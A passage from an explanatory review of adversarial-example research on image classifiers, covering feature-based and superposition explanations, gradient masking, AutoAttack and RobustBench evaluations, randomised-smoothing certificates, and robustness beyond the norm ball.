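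In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label, then trained an ordinary network on the results. It classified 85.4% of unmodified test pictures correctly, and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. An ordinary network trained on the original data classified only 4.5% correctly under the same attack. When they built the dataset from an ordinary network instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. Changing the data can therefore make ordinary training more robust, though the adversarially trained network still did much better, at 82.5%.

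The feature account also explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features should fool both. Ilyas's group trained five network designs on the fixed-rule dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Perturbations without features

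The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random labels it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 10% for guessing, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. With the fixed rule it reached only 6.8%, so the result of that version of the experiment still holds.

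The definition of a non-robust feature also drew criticism. Goh pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one produces such a feature. Ilyas's group accepted that the definition allows this, but replied that perturbing such features would not have taught the second network anything.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced perturbations that carry no transferable features at all. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten others, trained separately on the same task, on the right one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the results were:

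| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network's accuracy, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network's accuracy, labels shifted by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on his perturbed pictures learned to call cats "deer", as a person would expect from the labels. So the ball around a picture contains adversarial examples of both kinds, and the choice of attack determines which kind a researcher finds.

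Nakkiran also showed that overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin had proposed as the cause of adversarial examples, can create them when the data have no fragile features to learn. His pictures are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand an L∞ perturbation of 0.9. When a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its classification of almost every test picture. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data.

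Ilyas's group replied that they had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, which Nakkiran's results don't contradict. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They also noted that a new network could not learn from perturbations that did not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between bugs and features, and uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit the blind spots of one set of weights.

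Nakkiran's results are harder for the dimpled manifold model to explain. Shamir's group had proposed a purely geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment. The attack moves cat pictures below the first network's boundary and guacamole pictures above it. A second network, trained on the moved pictures with swapped labels, has to fit a boundary between them, and that boundary ends up close to the first one. But Nakkiran's perturbations also move pictures across the first network's boundary, and a second network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Crossing the boundary is therefore not enough to produce the result, and the direction of the perturbation must also affect other networks. Shamir and colleagues list this transfer between networks as the main problem their model leaves open.

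A perturbation can be off the manifold and still carry a signal, at least for the manifolds that researchers can build. An autoencoder that compresses 3,072 values into 128 discards fine detail, which can still predict the label. Shamir's group itself associates off-manifold directions with non-robust features, whereas Nakkiran's illustration places the features on the manifold and the meaningless part off it. The two papers disagree more about how much detail "manifold" should cover than about networks.

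### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the weakness comes from how a network stores its features, which neither account above covers. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, the layer can represent many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.01 through each, or 0.5 in total, to the feature's apparent strength.

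They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increases superposition, and it also made the networks more vulnerable to L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the input. Vulnerability dipped, however, where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these small networks changing either superposition or vulnerability changed the other.

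Researchers cannot yet adjust superposition directly in large networks, so they can only test how it changes with robustness, not the reverse. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a layer's activity using a few features at a time, to ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained against L2 attacks of various sizes. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in more robust classifiers, which suggests that these classifiers had less superposition. PGD examples also activated 351 features in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for unmodified pictures. Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis accept that adversarial examples may have other causes.

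*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a cleaner intervention in a simplified setting. With superposition removed, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. This is partly true by definition, because the only way left to change the network's answer was to make the new class's features outweigh the old one's, which also changes the correct label. In a more informative test, the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. The paper also proposes that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data lead different networks to arrange their features in similar ways, so the same features interfere.

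The superposition and non-robust-feature explanations of adversarial examples can both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines them: adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack into the same space. The dropped features had overlapped with others more, on average, than those the network kept.

### Pushing pictures back

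If attacks work by moving pictures off the manifold, a defender can try to move them back. Purification defences do this by passing each input through a generative model before classifying it. Early versions searched for the closest picture the model could produce. More recent ones use diffusion models, which add noise to the input and then remove it step by step. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

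At the end of 2018, Stutz and colleagues wrote that attackers had broken many kinds of defence, often with attacks designed to defeat them, and that only adversarial training had been shown to work. They added that many newer defences had not yet been thoroughly tested.

A better generative model may not solve two problems with purification. First, a white-box attacker can attack the purifier and the classifier as a single system, or search the generative model's codes for on-manifold errors, which purification would leave in place. Second, if ordinary accuracy depends partly on non-robust features, the purifier has to preserve the same fine detail that an attacker alters, because removing it may reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

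Attackers have begun to use the manifold as well. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold part of a perturbation exploits quirks of the substitute model and so transfers badly, much as Nakkiran's perturbations did. Its attack suppresses that part while staying within the budget, for example by resizing the picture or reducing the number of brightness levels. A defence that removes only off-manifold changes would therefore remove less of the perturbation.

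A related assumption appears in training methods. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) splits the robust error into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and treats the off-manifold part as negligible because so few data lie off the manifold. This is reasonable for natural inputs, but the rarity of natural data in a region offers no protection against an attacker, who chooses where to put the input.

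### What else robust training changes

Adversarial training has effects that matter even to someone who expects no attack. Tsipras's group found that large perturbations made against an adversarially trained network begin to resemble the target class, whereas those made against an ordinary network usually look like noise. The gradients of robust networks also look more meaningful, because they highlight parts of the picture that a person would consider relevant.

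Every account in this debate can explain this effect, so it doesn't favor any one of them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt, which keeps the gradient close to the manifold. Shamir's group say that adversarial training deepens the dimples, so moving along the manifold becomes a relatively better way to cross the boundary. Gorton and Lewis say that less superposition lets single units represent single features.

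Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of the effect for two normally distributed classes, where training against an L2 attacker can turn the classifier's gradient towards the line joining the classes' centres. They see the norm ball as a way of building a human preference into the network, by discouraging it from using features that small L2 changes can reverse. They also warn against explanation methods that only tidy up an ordinary network's gradients, since these may hide features that the network uses.

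Robust networks can also be useful starting points for other work. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) mentions that robust networks have succeeded on downstream tasks, which are tasks other than the one they were trained for. The ResNet18s that Gorton and Lewis studied came from a 2020 project that found that robust ImageNet networks often transfer better to new tasks, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. For these purposes, the best ε is the one that produces the most useful network, and it need not match what an attacker could do or what a person would fail to notice.

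## Attack-and-defence evaluations inside the ball

A measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model. Mądry's group found this with a network that resisted only adversarial examples made by a one-step attack. The standard rules therefore make the defender move first, so that the attacker can look for the attack that works best against the finished model.

Defences also get no credit for secrecy under these rules. Hiding a model's parameters may delay an attacker, but nobody can measure the delay in advance, and it ends when someone leaks the parameters or trains a good enough substitute model. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, treat white-box access as the worst case because it lets the attacker find the smallest perturbations.

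### Why a failed attack proves little

Most image networks contain units that pass their input on unchanged when it is positive (the unit is "on") and output zero when it is negative ("off"). When we know which units are on, the network is linear and easy to check. But if 300 units could be either on or off within the ball, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Deciding whether the ball contains an error is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

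Attacks follow gradients, and a defence can make the gradients useless without removing the errors, a problem called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every value in a picture to the nearest of 16 levels, a tiny change to the picture usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero and PGD stays where it started, even if the ball contains many errors. An attacker can get round this by keeping the rounding when computing the model's answer and ignoring it when computing gradients. The small neural networks in the 2013 PDF test masked their gradients by accident, because their scores were too flat for the plain attack to follow.

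In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design causes masking. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because a step such as rounding has no useful slope or because the calculation is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
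- Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. The gradient is then a product of many slopes, which can be huge or close to zero.

Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for all three types of obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

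A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication, since an attacker with more information should not do worse. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports the pattern in two published defences, CAAA and SODEF. Giving the white-box attack more steps and more random starting points also lowered SODEF's accuracy by about nine points, while the accuracy of the other defences in the comparison barely changed.

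Researchers also suspect gradient masking when a one-step attack beats a many-step one, or when an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that many papers treat five such signs as a conclusive test, although some defences that mask gradients do not show these signs.

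The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed several of these checks. It applies random transformations to a picture at different resolutions and combines the responses of the network's inner layers. Its reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image succeeded, and it produced recognisable cat features when aimed at "cat". A standard set of attacks gave a high but believable score.

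*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) nevertheless found that the defence masked gradients, and a stronger adaptive attack showed that it was less robust than its developers had claimed. An older defence, ME-Net, had also produced meaningful-looking perturbations but had little robustness. Perturbations that resemble the target class, which Tsipras's group saw in adversarially trained networks, therefore do not prove that a defence works.

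### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Carlini and colleagues responded to such failures in 2019 with a checklist for evaluations. Researchers should design attacks for the particular defence, try several different kinds, and check that each attack has converged, so that running it longer would not help. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, as a response to this advice. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

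- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss
- the same search with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong labels
- FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, as DeepFool does, while pulling the search back towards the original picture
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that needs no gradients

The different loss is there because a very confident network can make the usual one useless. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the network's highest and third-highest raw scores, and z_y is the score of the correct class, its basic form is

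$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 2. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is then −(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = −0.75. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, the network's answers and the DLR loss stay the same. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the usual cross-entropy loss and its gradient round to zero at ordinary computer precision. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, relied on the same kind of extreme confidence.

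AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a defender cannot weaken it by tuning it badly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that AutoAttack has been run on more than 50 models and that nearly all of them were less robust than the original papers had stated.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. Defenders may tune their models against a fixed attack, so the organisers invite outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks.

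No fixed set of attacks is likely to be strongest in every setting. Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Across seven datasets, the strongest attack depended on the kind of data, the threat model, and whether the target was adversarially trained.

### The best scores and what they cost

In 2017, Mądry's larger CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. The RobustBench record at the same perturbation budget is now 75.28%, under the stronger AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set that record by modifying a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu,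 Song and colleagues) came close with a different network design.

The top ImageNet model on RobustBench, also from Amini and colleagues, reaches 62.12%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% for a larger model that does not appear at the top of the leaderboard.

The last column below uses a comparison from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which reports a best ordinary accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

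| Model | Under AutoAttack | Unmodified pictures | Points below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255: Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255: Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255: Amini and colleagues | 75.28% | 93.63% | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255: Amini and colleagues | 62.12% | 78.80% | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255: Wang and colleagues | 71.0% | 83.9% | 7.1 |

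A loss of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 means about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures (6.4% instead of 0.5%). Part of the gap is because the best ordinary models use different designs. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary ones of identical design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, though these averages include many older and weaker defences. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

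The CIFAR-10 record is reported to two decimal places, but it is less certain than that precision implies. Amini and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of each channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern) in a trained network. They then modified the network to replace any value close to the mean with the mean. If the mean is 2.0, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation, everything between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. Small variations around the mean should carry little information about the picture but still be useful to an attacker.

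The slope is zero inside that band, as it is with rounding. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, but they also report that it helps against black-box attacks, which masking alone would not explain, and that an adaptive attack lowers the score only slightly. A better attack may still remove some of the 1.57 points they gained over the original network.

The same paper shows how much adversarially trained networks still overfit. Before any modification, one leading CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.44% of its training images under a PGD-type attack, but only 73.87% of the test images. Yang's group found a larger gap of this kind in 2020.

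These gains took a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, while the dataset itself has 50,000 real training images, and the training used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues gained 2.8 points by training their larger network for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network trained with a fast method. It uses the same 8/255 perturbation budget that Mądry's group adopted in 2017.

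### A ceiling set by pictures that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures each, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula that, for perfect synthetic pictures, reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

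Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The constant E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. For imperfect synthetic images, the full formula raises B and E by amounts that depend on image quality.

The fit indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and a network with fewer than a third as many parameters then beat it by about one point with the same training compute. The formula, when extrapolated much further, predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

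To find out what might cause such a ceiling, the research team looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. They were 25% less accurate on the altered versions. If people would label the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

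An altered picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the raters chose the same wrong label as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The exact ceiling is uncertain. The formula extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude of compute, and three colleagues are a small sample. CIFAR-10 images are also hard to recognise even without an attack, and the network's ordinary accuracy implies that it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 before any attack. The close match between the two estimates of 90% may be partly coincidence.

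The label-preservation assumption fails for some pictures at the usual budget. Yang's group had calculated that CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are far enough apart to allow a budget of about 27/255, but a picture can stop looking like a horse long before it comes close to any other picture in the dataset. Some of the errors defenders are trying to remove are therefore ones a person would also make, and training a network to give the original label in those cases would make its labels differ from people's.

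### Searching for the smallest perturbation again

AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget, ε, at a time. To plot robust accuracy against ε, Scionis and colleagues returned to the older approach of searching for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each picture. They ran a pool of attacks on 17 defences and chose combinations that worked well together within a fixed number of passes through the model.

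They then tested the combinations on 13 other defences. They scored each attack against a curve built from the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool had found for each picture, so an attack that matched the curve at every budget would score 100%. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under L∞, but as low as 93.7% under L2. The largest new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 defences under L∞, on 12 under L2, and on all 13 under L1.

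AutoAttack is therefore already close to the best known attacks under L∞, the norm that most defences use. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about one point higher than under AutoAttack. Existing attacks are thus unlikely to make the scores of adversarially trained networks collapse as those of masked defences did. Nobody can rule out a better attack, because AutoAttack has been compared only with known ones.

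An L1 budget limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks need the large changes to a few pixels that they usually produce. They kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. In 18 tests on ordinary networks, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%. The cap had to be applied throughout the search, because trimming a finished perturbation gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower.

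In one of these tests, an attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and on 67.25% with perturbations capped at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some errors. Shirian and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the search. The cap's effect varied more among adversarially trained networks.

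### Certificates from random noise

A certificate avoids the problem of missed errors because it covers every attack within its radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget. One family of verifiers follows the whole ball through the network, calculating the range of values each unit could take. This takes a great deal of computation for large networks. The 2026 paper uses networks with seven layers.

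Randomised smoothing works with almost any network, because it treats the network as a voter:

1. Add random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the picture, and record the network's answer.
2. Repeat this many times with fresh noise, and return the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower limit p_A on the winning class's true share, and a cautious upper limit p_B on the runner-up's.
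4. Compute the radius

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ⁻¹ is the same function of the normal distribution as in the sphere theorem. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −1.28, so r = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. No perturbation with an L2 length below 0.32 can change the result of the vote.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. If a picture lies 0.32 from this boundary, or 1.28 standard deviations, the noise leaves it on the correct side 90% of the time. An attacker has to move the picture 0.32 to make the vote a tie. For any other arrangement of the classes that gives the same vote shares, the attacker has to move it at least as far.

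A radius of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows each value to change by about 1.5/255. A perturbation of 8/255 in every value has an L2 length of 1.74. With the same σ, even 100,000 unanimous votes would give a radius of only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. More noise allows a larger radius for the same votes, but it makes the picture harder to recognise, so the votes become less one-sided. The certificate applies only to the voting system, not to the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

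### Whether a certificate gives security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that people read too much into these guarantees. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. Researchers know the correct labels in a test set, so they can count only the certified answers that are right. A deployed system doesn't have those labels, and an altered picture that the model mislabels can still receive a certificate.

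Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, always with 75% of the vote. If the runner-up gets the rest and σ = 0.25, every input has a certified radius of 0.17, although the classifier is useless.

They also warn that publishing the radius helps attackers, who can then skip searching inside it because no attack there can succeed. Norm-based certificates are also unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, so a company that trusts the word "guarantee" might neglect other protections. In their view, only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information in practice.

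Cullen and colleagues concede that the answer cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified radius, and the best reply starts from there. The guarantee also works in reverse. Suppose the attacker's L2 budget is 0.25, and the system labels the picture it receives "dog" with a certified radius of 0.32. The original picture lies within 0.25 of the one received, so the system would have labelled it "dog" too. The label may be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. If the radius had been 0.20, the attack might have changed the label.

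A certified radius larger than the attacker's budget rules out a successful attack, even when nobody knows the correct label. It does not correct the model's ordinary mistakes. It also gives no protection against an attacker who ignores the budget, so its value for security depends on whether the norm ball describes what attackers do.

### What the white-box assumption buys and costs

White-box access makes claims of robustness easy to refute. Anyone who has the model can design a new attack, and other researchers can check the result in minutes. If defenders kept their models secret, an attack might fail only because the attacker had trained a poor substitute model, and many of the defences that have been broken would probably still seem robust.

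The drawback is that the test gives little information about how models fare against weaker attackers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used a simpler attack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Two such models might differ considerably in how well they resist an attacker who can only send queries, yet score almost the same under AutoAttack. RobustBench's ban on randomness also excludes defences that might force such an attacker to make many more queries.

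How much accuracy a defender should give up for robustness also depends on the attacker. The best robust models are roughly 4 to 12 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best ordinary models, in exchange for resisting an attacker who can compute exact gradients through the model. That may be worthwhile if the parameters are public. An owner who keeps them secret and limits queries needs to know how well the more accurate, undefended model resists query attacks, which a white-box score does not measure.

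## Tests of whether robustness carries beyond the ball

Researchers meant the norm ball to be a practice problem whose solution would also work against other attacks. They can test this by taking a network trained to resist perturbations within one ball and attacking it with perturbations outside that ball. Comparing the result with that of an undefended network under the same attack shows how much the training helped, if at all.

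### The MNIST network under other attacks

Mądry's group trained their MNIST network for L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and invited other researchers to break it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, called the limit unrealistic and dropped it. Their attack, EAD, minimises

$$c\cdot\text{penalty}(x+\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2,$$

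where the penalty is Carlini and Wagner's. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels, and with β = 0 the formula gives Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Sharma and Chen never used the defended network's gradients. They trained three undefended networks of the same design, altered 1,000 digits to fool those, and showed the results to the defended network.

At a low confidence setting, EAD fooled the network on 39.9% of the digits, compared with 4.9% for the plain L2 attack. At a higher setting, EAD fooled it on 94.5%, with perturbations that averaged 34 in L1 size. PGD also fooled the network almost every time once its budget reached 0.8, but its perturbations averaged 271 in L1 size and covered the digit in visible noise.

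Sharma and Chen judged from printed examples that EAD's changes were hard to see. But an L1 size of 34 is large for MNIST. Goodfellow found a 7 and a 9 in the dataset that are only 19.9 apart, so the correct label can change within an L1 ball of radius 34.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, ran a stricter test, with budgets of 10 under L1 and 2 under L2. A network trained like Mądry's was 12.1% accurate under L1 attacks and 11.3% under L2 attacks. An undefended network scored 12.4% and 8.5%, so almost none of the robustness carried over.

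If PGD had been the only attack used, the network would have seemed robust under L2 as well. PGD left it 78.1% accurate, whereas the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's answers, left it 14.0% accurate. Because of the thresholds in the network's first layer, PGD can't use the gradient to find which black pixels are worth raising above 0.3. An L∞ attacker limited to changes of 0.3 can't cross that threshold anyway, so this problem doesn't distort PGD's results inside the original ball.

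Training on a larger ball did not help either. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with budgets of 0.4 and above, its accuracy fell to 10% or 11% even on unmodified digits, about the accuracy of always guessing the same digit.

Gilmer and colleagues ignored distance and required only that a person could still read the digit. They marked every pixel within two steps of a bright one as foreground and let the attacker change all the others. Under this attack, the network's accuracy was 0%. They also drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle and tried new lines until the network made a mistake. This took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the network.

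These pictures are so far from the originals that any ball large enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits, so no choice of ε would have covered the background attack while keeping the correct label the same throughout the ball.

By June 2018 Goodfellow had concluded that defences "do not generalize out of the norm ball". His conclusion included certified defences, since each certificate applies to only one ball. He expected more from methods that don't train directly on the test measure, such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming fully confident.

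### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. An attacker chooses only the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so the researchers could try a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations on each picture.

| Network | Unmodified | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 |
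|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network easier to fool because it weakened the network against shifts. Under shifts alone, its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network, while under rotations alone the two were about equal. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training raised accuracy against the full grid of rotations and shifts by about three percentage points.

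Accuracy after one random change matters even without an attacker, because people sometimes take crooked photographs. L∞ training lowered this accuracy on both datasets, although on CIFAR-10 it fell much less than accuracy on unmodified pictures.

Gradient attacks work badly for rotating and shifting images. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random changes cut it to 20.1%. The loss has many separate peaks as angle and position vary, and gradient steps get stuck on low ones.

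Training on rotations and shifts can fix much of this weakness. Engstrom and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on the worst of ten random changes to each picture, which raised accuracy against the grid from 3% to 69%. Accuracy reached 82% when they also used a somewhat wider range of changes in training and took a vote over several random versions of each test picture. On ImageNet the same combination raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Combining L∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate losses.

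### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a defender cannot always make a model robust by training it on every known kind of attack. Their proof uses the task with which Tsipras's group had shown a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

In the earlier example of that task, an L∞ budget of 0.06 is enough to disguise all 10,000 weak features but not to flip the one strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but would need a budget of 600 to disguise all the weak ones.

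An input whose strong feature looks positive and whose weak features look negative could be a positive example after the L∞ attack or a negative example after the L1 attack, so any answer is wrong for one of them. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100% for every classifier. The average is 50%, which a classifier could also get by ignoring its input.

Results on real images were less discouraging. The last row of the table below shows the network trained on whichever attack did the most damage to each image. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budgets were 4/255 under L∞ and about 7.8 under L1.

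| Trained against | MNIST, L∞ | MNIST, L1 | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, worst of the three | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L1 | CIFAR-10, worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
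| All norms tested | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on both attacks was 5.3 points less accurate under L∞ and 3.7 points less accurate under L1 than a network trained only on that attack. On MNIST, accuracy fell by between 16 and 19 points, partly because the network again learned thresholds that hide the gradient from L1 and L2 attacks. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

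Some robustness carried over between norms, but very unevenly. Training against L1 attacks raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under L∞ attacks from 0% to 53.4%, while training against L∞ attacks raised its accuracy under L1 attacks to only 16.4%. On MNIST, training against L1 or L2 attacks helped against the other but not against L∞.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train on several norms, suggests that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might fall if the attacks were restarted from several random points. But they report restarting their main gradient attacks 40 times on MNIST and 20 times on CIFAR-10.

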